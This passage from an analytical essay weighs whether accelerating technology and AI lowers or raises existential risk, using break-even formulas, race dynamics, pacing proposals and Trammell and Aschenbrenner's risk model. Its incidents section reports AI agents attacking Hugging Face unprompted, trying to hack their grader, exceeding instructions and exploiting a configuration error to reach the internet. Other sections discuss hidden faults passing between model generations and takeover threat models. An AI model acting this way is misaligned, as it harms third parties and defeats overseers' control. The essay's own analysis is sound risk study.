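The estimates are more useful for judging how often a disaster would lead to extinction. Tournament experts gave nuclear war an 8% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 0.55% chance of causing extinction, which implies that about 7% of such catastrophes would end in extinction. The superforecasters' figures, 4% and 0.074%, imply about 2%. The same calculation for AI gives 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Dividing one median by another is crude, but both groups evidently thought that an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Alexander suggests that this is because AI could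 deliberately hunt down survivors on remote islands, whom a nuclear war would probably miss.

Grilo's numbers imply similar shares. If nuclear war kills at least a tenth of humanity, extinction follows in about 2.6% of cases, compared with 0.7% for climate change. None of these shares includes the chance that survivors never rebuild, which could add a few percentage points, or much more for someone who gives great weight to the loss of coal and knowledge.

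### The break-even condition

If survival is all that matters, whether acceleration is worth the risk depends on four probabilities. Let q be the chance of a civilizational collapse at the normal pace of technology, and q′ the lower chance with acceleration. Let e be the chance that a collapse is terminal, meaning that humanity dies out or never recovers. Let p be the amount by which acceleration raises the risk of a terminal AI takeover.

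At the normal pace, humanity avoids a terminal collapse with probability 1 − qe. If people hurry, humanity has to avoid both a terminal collapse and the added takeover risk. Assuming that the two are independent, it does so with probability (1 − q′e)(1 − p). Hurrying therefore improves the odds only if

(1 − q′e)(1 − p) > 1 − qe

which rearranges to

p < (q − q′)e / (1 − q′e)

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that hurrying cuts the chance of collapse from 20% to 5%. The most takeover risk it can add without lowering the chance of survival is then:

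| Chance that a collapse is terminal (e) | Limit on added takeover risk (p) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 15.8% |

The limit is nearly proportional to e, so someone who thinks most collapses are recoverable should accept very little extra risk from AI, even to prevent a collapse that is quite likely. In this example, an added takeover risk of 5% is justified only if a collapse has at least about a one-in-three chance of being terminal. Rodriguez puts the chance that high only for losses above 99.99%. It could be that high after smaller losses if permanent failure to recover is much more likely than she thinks.

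Because p is only the added risk, it is not directly comparable with Christiano's 50%. If the risk of terminal takeover is a at the normal pace and a′ if people hurry, then p = (a′ − a)/(1 − a). If a is 10%, the limit on a′ is about 10.14% when e is 1%, and 16.9% when e is 50%. A supporter of acceleration who thinks that speed makes almost no difference to AI risk could accept even the stricter limit.

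The condition gives no weight to deaths in a collapse from which humanity recovers, even if billions die. Those deaths are a strong reason to prevent collapse, but they do not change the odds of long-term survival.

It also assumes that e stays the same, although new technology could change how deadly a collapse would be. If hurrying changes e to e′, the limit becomes (qe − q′e′)/(1 − q′e′). In the example, suppose the faster progress that makes collapse less likely also produces the drones and biological weapons that Rodriguez's commenter feared, raising the chance that a collapse is terminal from 1% to 4%. The risk of a terminal collapse is then 0.2% at either pace, so hurrying would lower the chance of survival if it added any takeover risk.

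## How faster AI development raises the risk of takeover

The break-even condition depends on p, the amount by which faster development raises the risk of AI takeover. Nobody has measured p, but there are good reasons to think it is above zero. Developers can retrain or switch off an AI system that pursues the wrong goals only until it becomes capable enough to stop them, so they have to find its faults before then. Faster development makes takeover more likely if it cuts the time they have to find those faults by more than it cuts the time they need.

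### Safety work that takes time

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that technology can speed up without people and institutions speeding up too. If safety research doesn't keep pace with AI development, it will be less far along when dangerous systems arrive. The paper compares a tenfold acceleration with a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

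Safety research has the same problem wherever it depends on human judgment or on watching a system for a long time. Suppose developers are eight years away from an AI that could resist correction, and learning to make it safe takes six years. Four of those years are coding and experiments that AI can speed up, and the other two are deliberation and long trials. At the normal pace, developers finish the safety work two years early. If AI makes the coding and experiments, and all the work on the dangerous system, four times as fast, the system arrives in two years but the safety work takes three, with one year for coding and experiments and two for deliberation and trials.

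In general, let C be the years of capability work, A the years of safety work that AI can speed up, and H the years that it can't. When AI multiplies the speed by k, the safety work finishes too late if

k > (C − A)/H

In the example, that is any speed-up of more than twofold. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all safety research would set H close to zero, and then speed would hardly matter. But people would still have to check the work of an AI they don't yet trust, which is one of the hardest parts of the research to speed up.

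The Forethought paper claims that human decisions would struggle to keep up with rapid progress, but not that rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace.

### Competition and slow institutions

A company may skip tests that it knows are worthwhile if a rival is close behind. Imagine two companies competing for a market worth 100. They split it if they behave alike, but a company that skips safety tests while its rival runs them gets 80. The chance of a catastrophe that costs each company 500 is 2% if both test, 6% if one does and 10% if neither does. One company's expected gains are then:

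| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 40 | −10 |
| Company skips tests | 50 | 0 |

The company gains 10 by skipping the tests, whatever the rival does. If both companies skip them for this reason, each ends up with nothing instead of 40. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the American AI companies, whose leaders increasingly thought that a slowdown might be necessary but that none of them could risk slowing down alone.

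Dario Amodei thinks a good reputation for safety can counteract this pressure. In the example, testing becomes the better choice if skipping it would lose the company staff and customers worth more than 10. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. But he acknowledges that a leading company also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that even Anthropic's standard of safety is far too low.

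A law that required every company to run the tests would remove the advantage of skipping them, but legislatures are slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Legislation in the United States has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. If AI progress doubles in speed and Congress still takes two years to pass a law, AI will advance as much in that time as it used to in four years.

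### AI that helps to build AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the faster improvement. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

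The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, a far larger gain than the improvement in the models themselves. The employees may be exaggerating, or much of the research, which people still direct, may depend on things that AI doesn't speed up.

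This feedback leaves fewer chances to correct a mistake. When one model helps to build the next, it can pass on a hidden fault. Evaluators who need three months to find the fault can do so before the company builds a successor if a new generation arrives once a year. If a new generation arrives every month, the faulty model will already have three successors by then, each more capable than the last and perhaps better at hiding the fault.

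Amodei therefore wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model (one of the most capable) to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, whereas a 14-day wait would allow 26. Only the 90-day wait would give the evaluators in the example time to finish. The 14-day wait mainly stops a company from using a new model to work on its successor immediately. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it.

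### The case for not building it now

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI with anything like present methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that engineers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, rather than by writing it line by line. The engineers can't read the system's goals from those numbers. Many different goals would produce the same behavior in training, so the system will probably end up with goals that nobody intended.

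Dave Rollo explains in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. An AI much smarter than people could take those resources and prevent the interference. It wouldn't need to hate people to harm them, just as people have driven many species close to extinction without hating them, by using their land for something else. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from an AI takeover that killed everyone.

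The weakest step in the argument is the one from unintended goals to lethal ones. Current models mostly do what people ask, and developers can study each version before they build the next. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a method can work on every system people can control and then fail on the first one they can't. Neither side can settle this by experiment without building such a system, so the disagreement is largely about how much we can learn from weaker systems.

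Yudkowsky and Soares also want the benefits of superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they call "now or never" a false dichotomy, because people could take the time to build superintelligence properly and have the benefits later. One objection is that people whom AI could have cured would die during the delay. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence that kills everyone would kill those patients too. They would rather speed up gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI, and preserve the brains of the dying until medicine can revive them. They add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

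They would presumably answer the escape argument the same way. They compare the gamble to jumping off a cliff because you feel uncomfortable at high altitude, when you could look for a path down the mountain. Deficit reduction and forest protection are such paths. But their answer is convincing only if superintelligence is very likely to kill everyone. For someone who puts the chance at 5%, delay means lost lives, and brain preservation does little to reduce that loss, since nobody has ever revived a preserved brain.

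Many others also support a ban. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute proposing a moratorium on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have since proposed a permanent ban.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being told to. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). That summer other OpenAI agents exceeded their instructions while searching government websites. In one case they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI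 pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

OpenAI halted development after the Hugging Face attack and again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1, less than a week after announcing the second pause. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Condon reports that the company expects to have to pause again as AI develops and other problems emerge.

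These incidents are good evidence that capable agents sometimes break rules to complete a task and that companies can fail to contain them. They are much weaker evidence about takeover, because the damage was small, human errors such as the faulty configuration played a part, and the published accounts don't describe agents trying to gain lasting control over people. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. No swarm has yet shown such capabilities, and even one that built this botnet would be a long way from controlling the world's governments and armies.

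The pauses suggest that some safety work needs only a little time. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and The Straits Times reports that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But these were mostly repairs to containment and computer security, so they don't show that a few weeks, or even a few years, would be enough to learn how to give a superintelligence the right goals.

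Many people in the AI industry want a way to slow down. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace progress across the industry, as quoted by Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter does not demand a stop or a pause.

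Amodei went further in September by calling for slower progress now. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek a wider agreement. In November he proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, safety tests and limits on self-improvement. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the September proposal, and mentions the suspicion that it was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Even if the proposal was sincere, agreement among executives is better evidence of how worried they are than of how likely a takeover is.

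### Arguments against a delay

Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. A developer with a one-year lead can spend six months on extra tests and stay ahead, but an eighteen-month delay would put a rival in front. If the rival is less careful, the delay could increase the risk of takeover.

The more developers there are, the harder it is to rely on restraint. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to build, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A pause by the most cautious company would barely reduce that chance, but an enforceable agreement could reduce it a great deal.

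Such an agreement looks difficult now. Condon reports that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Alberto quotes China's *Global Times* as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Chip restrictions may protect the lead that makes a slowdown possible, but they may also make China less willing to join it.

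Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough that competition with China is not a strong objection to a pause. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei said yes, his objection would be mainly about enforcement, which better monitoring could address. If he said no, his disagreement with Yudkowsky would be about how dangerous the technology is.

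A delay could also make later progress more abrupt. The computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If companies kept adding computing power at that rate during a two-year ban on larger training runs, the first run afterward could use about 20 times as much as the last one before it. Developers would skip the intermediate models, in which they might have noticed a problem while it was still small.

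But companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger models. If the available computing power grew by only 40% a year, the jump after two years would be about twofold. Governments could also limit the size of the first training runs after the ban. The danger of a sudden jump is greatest with a short pause that is expected to end on a known date, because companies have a reason to stockpile chips and save up ideas. A permanent limit on the rate of growth would largely avoid that danger.

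Timing matters too, because safety researchers need suitable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying them for these dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Nick Bostrom has also proposed a short pause at a late stage.

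This is a reason to save the delay for when it will be most useful, but it can also become an excuse for never starting it. The next model will always be more informative than the present one, and at some point it will be too dangerous to study. Researchers could also keep studying existing models during a pause in building larger ones. If they can learn as much from today's models as Amodei says, they could use a longer pause well.

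### AI as a cause of collapse

AI could cause an economic collapse by displacing workers too quickly, though in the escape argument it is the alternative to collapse. Suppose AI eventually forces 20% of workers to change jobs, and each takes a year to find a new one. Spread over 20 years, this adds about one percentage point to the unemployment rate. Over four years it adds about five, roughly as much as the recession of 2007–09 did in the United States. With so many people looking for work at once, the search would probably take longer than a year, and if AI could also do the new jobs, many people would never find one.

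Production could rise while millions of people lost their incomes, so this wouldn't necessarily be an economic collapse. Governments could tax the owners of the machines and support everyone else. The greater danger is that governments would act too late and unemployed people would turn to leaders who promised to tear the system down. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary warned of this kind of upheaval.

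AI could also cause a crisis by failing to meet investors' expectations. Companies build data centers because they expect revenue later. If the revenue doesn't come, they cancel their orders, share prices fall and suppliers lay off workers. The damage depends largely on who takes the losses. When internet shares crashed in 2000, shareholders bore most of the loss and the US recession was mild. In 2008 banks had borrowed heavily to finance mortgages, and their losses spread through the world economy. An AI crash would be more dangerous if banks and pension funds had lent much of the money. In either case, a recession would reduce tax revenue and make the government debt that Musk worries about harder to repay.

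AI's demand for energy is a smaller concern for now. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, just under 3% of the world's total and a little more than double their 2024 use. Even if coal plants supplied all of the increase, world greenhouse gas emissions would rise by only about 1%. The added demand could still strain local power grids. But the AI-driven growth that is supposed to rescue the economy could also rapidly expand industry, which might push energy and land use far beyond these projections.

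People could also lose control gradually, without any AI trying to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, AI companies pay most of the taxes, and machines guard the borders, leaders have less reason to care what ordinary people want. These losses can reinforce each other, because a company that replaces its workers gains money it can use to lobby against laws that would protect them.

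Countries that depend on oil are a partial comparison, because rulers can more easily ignore the public when the government gets its money from oil instead of taxes. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them. People who still had votes and shares in AI companies might similarly keep control. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would last once nobody needed human labor. If they are right, making each AI system obedient wouldn't be enough to keep people in control, because obedient systems could still do the work that makes people unnecessary.

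The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes two kinds of existential risk from AI, "decisive" and "accumulative". A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a sudden takeover. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of trust and economic disruption weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Accumulative risk resembles the cascades that Kemp and colleagues describe for climate change, and neither account establishes that a breakdown of society would lead to extinction.

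Slower development would probably help with job losses by giving workers and governments time to adjust. It would help less with gradual disempowerment, which could happen over fifty years as easily as over ten. To prevent it, people would need to decide in advance which powers humans should keep, and use any extra time to put that decision into effect.

### How a crisis would change AI development

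An economic crisis could slow AI down. Training large models takes enormous amounts of money, chips and electricity, and investors might stop funding it. One reader of Rollo's article had hoped that a shortage of cheap energy would save humanity from AI, but came to think that AI was moving too fast and that technology companies would get the remaining energy first.

A crisis could also make AI more dangerous. Companies short of cash might cut safety teams before they cut work on their next product. A government close to default might relax its rules in the hope of faster growth, especially if it accepted Musk's view that nothing else could save it. Tension between countries would make it harder for them to agree on a common pace of AI development. The effect on takeover risk probably depends on how severe the crisis is, since a deep depression could stop the largest projects, while a milder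 one might mainly weaken oversight.

The break-even condition has to include the collapses that faster development might cause. In the earlier example, hurrying cut the chance of collapse from 20% to 5% and one collapse in ten was terminal, so the limit on added takeover risk was 1.5 percentage points. If rapid automation added ten points to the chance of collapse, the chance with hurrying would be 15%, and the limit would fall to about half a point. If it added more than fifteen points, hurrying would lower the chance of survival even with no added risk of takeover.

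## Why faster growth may lower total risk

Faster progress could make AI more dangerous and still lower the total risk humanity faces over its entire future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers this total. If the world is already dangerous and safer technology is coming, each year before it arrives adds some risk, so it may be best to reach it quickly.

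Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote the first draft alone in 2019. The economist Philip Trammell joined him for later versions, and by December 2024 they had replaced the original model with a simpler one. They revised their main conclusion again in December 2025.

### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world in which the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard added up over time, but they add it up over levels of technology instead. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, the world takes a time of dA/Ȧ to advance by a small step dA, so

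X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Total risk is an integral over levels of technology, starting from today's. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there, so moving faster through any range of levels lowers the total.

Suppose the world faces a hazard of 0.1% a year for 20 years, then 0.2% a year for another 20, and is practically safe after that. The cumulative hazard is 0.02 + 0.04, or 0.06, and the chance of survival is about 94.2%. If people get through the first stage in 10 years instead of 20, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.05 and the chance of survival rises to 95.1%. Someone living in year 15 would face twice the hazard they would have faced otherwise, and might blame the speed-up for making the world more dangerous. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that this impression may be an "illusion of risky growth".

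The result holds only if the gain in speed lasts. If people rush through the first stage in 10 years but then take 30 over the second, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.06, or 0.07, which is worse than if they had never hurried. This could happen if companies raced to build dangerous AI and then got stuck for decades before learning to make it safe.

The argument also requires the hazard to fall toward zero eventually. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed of growth. Catastrophe is also certain if the hazard falls toward zero too slowly for its total over time to stay finite. A temporary acceleration can't change that, but a permanent one can if it makes the hazard fall fast enough. For example, suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year today and halves each time technology doubles. If technology grows by 2% a year forever, the hazard adds up to 0.05 and the chance of survival is 95%. If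 technology instead improves by the same fixed amount every year, the total has no limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, though the chance of surviving a million years is still 61%.

Permanent stagnation at a dangerous level is worse, because the hazard never falls and the chance of survival shrinks toward zero much sooner. Aschenbrenner's lesson for a general audience was that "it is stagnation that is risky", as quoted in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*. By contrast, a ten-year pause in progress at a hazard of 0.1% a year adds only 0.01 to the total hazard, which lowers a 65% chance of survival to about 64.4%.

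In this simple version, people can become safer only by inventing something. Real societies have other options. The United States and Russia, for example, have dismantled most of their nuclear warheads without new technology. The model also gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that anyone who speeds up progress on this basis alone is acting on "blind hope".

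### Why richer societies might buy more safety

To supply a reason, they add a planner who chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. Consumption is

C = Ax

where A is now the most that society could consume and x is the share it allows itself. If x is 0.9, society gives up a tenth of its potential consumption, perhaps by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

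δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and giving up 10% of consumption cuts the hazard by 19%. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption constant, x falls by half, so the hazard is 2 × ¼, or half its previous level. The hazard falls in this case only because β is larger than α. Otherwise, people could reduce the hazard only by letting their consumption shrink toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

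How much the planner gives up depends on how much people enjoy extra consumption. The model measures this with a standard utility function:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

Death and a life with consumption of 1 both have a utility of zero. If risk aversion γ is 1.5, consumption of 4 gives a utility of 1, consumption of 16 gives 1.5, and consumption of 64 gives 1.75. Each quadrupling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before, and utility can never exceed 2.

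The planner keeps giving up consumption until losing another 1% would hurt as much as the added safety would help. Let v be the value of civilization's future, discounted at whatever rate the planner chooses. The two sides balance when

δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv)

The numerator measures how much a 1% change in consumption matters. When γ is 1.5 and consumption quadruples, the numerator falls by half. The value of the future does not fall, since a richer civilization has more to lose. The planner therefore accepts at most half as much hazard as before. In this model, safety is a luxury that people buy more of as they get richer.

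In a poor society, by contrast, the planner uses every new technology in full, because people value each bit of consumption highly and have a less valuable future to protect. While x stays at 1, the hazard grows along with technology. At some point safety becomes worth giving up some consumption for, so x starts to fall, and the hazard falls too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve that Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality and others later applied to pollution.

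Whether the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to survive depends on γ:

| Risk aversion | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| γ below 1 | Settles at a constant level | Zero |
| γ equal to 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| γ above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future levels off while extra consumption matters less and less. The planner gives up enough consumption to drive the hazard toward zero. When γ is below 1, utility grows without limit, and people's desire to consume more grows as fast as their desire to protect the future. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard does fall toward zero, but so slowly that its total over time still grows without limit.

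Growth can shorten civilization's life if γ is below 1. If γ is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, and α and β are as before, the hazard settles at 0.5% a year. Civilization could then expect to last about 200 more years, compared with 1,000 if growth had stopped when the hazard was 0.1% a year.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that put γ above 1. That evidence comes from choices such as how much people work and save, so applying it to the survival of humanity is a big step. But the step is reasonable in one respect, because the model assumes only that ordinary people care more about staying alive as they get richer, not that they care much about the distant future.

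If policy responds in this way, acceleration helps for two reasons besides the shorter exposure. People become rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner. And if the planner expects faster growth, the future looks more valuable, which justifies more caution today. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, making society permanently 10% richer changes safety policy about as much as making it more patient by cutting its discount rate by a tenth, for instance from 2% to 1.8%.

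### What ten years of progress is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this world with γ at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2, and the discount rate and the growth rate of technology both at 2% a year. They start in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and place the present 75 years later. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year to match a figure that Nicholas Stern assumed, rather than measured, in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change.

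The hazard keeps rising for about 25 more years, to a peak of roughly 0.18% a year, then takes another century to fall back to today's level. By then, according to the model's formulas, society gives up around 70% of what it could consume, although people are still more than three times as rich as today. The chance that humanity never suffers a man-made existential catastrophe from now on is about 65%.

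Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of these numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the numbers are not forecasts. The simulated society also makes no sacrifices for safety until the hazard starts to fall, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They say that assuming extremely effective first safety measures would fix this. For comparison, they cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They think the true sacrifice is much larger, because it also includes what regulation prevents people from producing.

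Next they suppose that all technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years. Potential consumption rises by 22%, and the world skips the risk it would have faced during those years:

∫₀¹⁰ 0.001 e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05(e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

The chance of survival is multiplied by e^0.011, so it rises from 65% to about 65.7%.

A gain of 0.7 percentage points is small for advancing every technology by a decade overnight, which nobody can do. A somewhat more realistic policy might raise the growth of technology from 2% to 3% a year for twenty years, and by similar arithmetic that would add just under one percentage point. When billions of lives are at stake, even a fraction of a point is worth a lot. But if the ten-year jump also added a 1.1% chance of a terminal AI takeover, it would no longer improve the odds of survival. For a one-year jump, an extra 0.1% chance would be enough to cancel the gain.

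The case for speed is much stronger if the acceleration is permanent and very large. If AI made all technology advance ten times as fast from now on, the world would follow the same curve in a tenth of the time, cumulative risk would fall from 0.43 to about 0.04, and the chance of survival would rise to roughly 96%. This result requires safety policy to change ten times as fast too, which legislatures and safety researchers find hard to do. The calculation also leaves out transition risk.

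### The safest growth rate

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". If the world is growing more slowly than that, speeding up makes people both richer and safer. If it is growing faster, they have to choose between getting richer sooner and being safer.

This allows that growth may be too fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, quotes their explanation. If running many risky experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, faster growth adds transition risk, and the safest rate may be finite. They add that it remains above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. But knowing only that the safest rate is above zero is little help in deciding what to do now, because technology is already advancing. The safest rate could be 1% a year or 10%,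 and people would need to know which before deciding whether to speed up.

Popular accounts tend to leave this out. 2PM concludes that slowing progress usually makes the failure of civilization more likely. It compares the world to brands that survive a market upheaval by launching products faster, but ignores the brands that moved fast and went bankrupt. Competitors could replace those brands, but nothing would replace a civilization. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter post about the 2024 draft, concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The model is about all technologies advancing together, so it doesn't support that conclusion about AI alone.

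Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They mention a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, which people might read as saying that society should never give up much consumption for safety, and say their results don't support that view.

### Whether the danger is temporary

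This argument depends on whether today's danger is temporary, an idea known as the time of perils hypothesis. Whether the danger is temporary also greatly affects how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. If the risk is 20% in every century forever, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk disappears after this century, removing this century's risk raises from 80% to 100% the chance of a future that might last millions of years. Muñoz Morán builds on a model by Ord, David Thorstad and Thomas Adamczewski to study how the value of reducing existential risk varies with assumptions like these.

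The philosopher Thorstad has objected that people mostly assert the time of perils without defending it well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with him about earlier writers, and in their slides they describe the claim as "defended surprisingly little, for its importance". They offer the Kuznets curve as the missing defense. Thorstad also criticized the model in an earlier draft of their paper, but they believe the current version withstands his criticism.

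The model shows that a time of perils could arise from ordinary human preferences, which gives the hypothesis more support than it had before. But it doesn't establish that we are living in one, because that would require safety measures to stay effective enough as technology advances, and nobody has measured α or β for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI.

Aschenbrenner's first draft treated this question as more open. It defined the hazard rate as δ̄C^ε H^(−β), where C is total consumption and H is total output of safety goods, such as locks that prevent the unauthorized launch of a nuclear weapon. Doubling both multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−β). If ε is smaller than β, the world gets safer as it grows, even if people never raise the share of resources they devote to safety. If ε is moderately larger, the hazard can rise and then fall, as in the later model. But if ε is much larger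 and the difficulty of finding new ideas increases fast enough, no policy can prevent an eventual catastrophe. Aschenbrenner called the difference between ε and β a measure of how fragile the world is.

Policy is the other weak point. Richer countries have greatly reduced soot and sulfur pollution, which harms their own people. They have been slower to cut carbon dioxide, because much of the damage falls on other countries and later generations. Existential risk is like carbon dioxide in this respect. Suppose ten equal countries each control a tenth of the risk and care only about their own people. Each country bears the full cost of its precautions but gets a tenth of the benefit, so at any level of wealth it accepts a hazard ten times as high as the planner would. The hazard could still fall as all ten got richer, but from a much higher peak.

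Rivalry between governments could prevent even that. When Aschenbrenner presented his draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the researcher Carl Shulman objected that competition drives the danger more than low consumption does. A single planner acting for the whole world would have no use for nuclear arsenals. Governments build them because they fear other governments, and that fear doesn't necessarily fade with wealth. A richer country can spend more on missiles as well as on safety. Citing later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be far from optimal. They also acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

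In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner note that the Kuznets curve holds only if nothing, such as poor coordination, stops people from acting on the danger. In their own simulations of gradually increasing risk, the hazard rises with consumption, either by an equal amount each time consumption doubles or toward an upper limit. It never falls, so growth brings catastrophe closer. Economists can therefore get opposite results about growth from plausible formulas, and the historical record, with about eight decades of nuclear weapons and no existential catastrophes, is too short to show which formula is right.

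### A benefit that takes centuries

The graphs in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft covered centuries. One reader pointed out in the forum discussion that faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first hundred years.

Similarly, in the 2024 simulation, jumping ahead ten years removes the next decade of risk but brings a later decade of risk into any fixed period. Over the next fifty years, the skipped decade has a hazard of about 0.12% a year and the added one about 0.15%, so the jump lowers the chance of surviving those fifty years by around 0.3 percentage points. The jump takes about a century to break even, and the full 0.7-point gain in the chance of survival comes only over the very long run.

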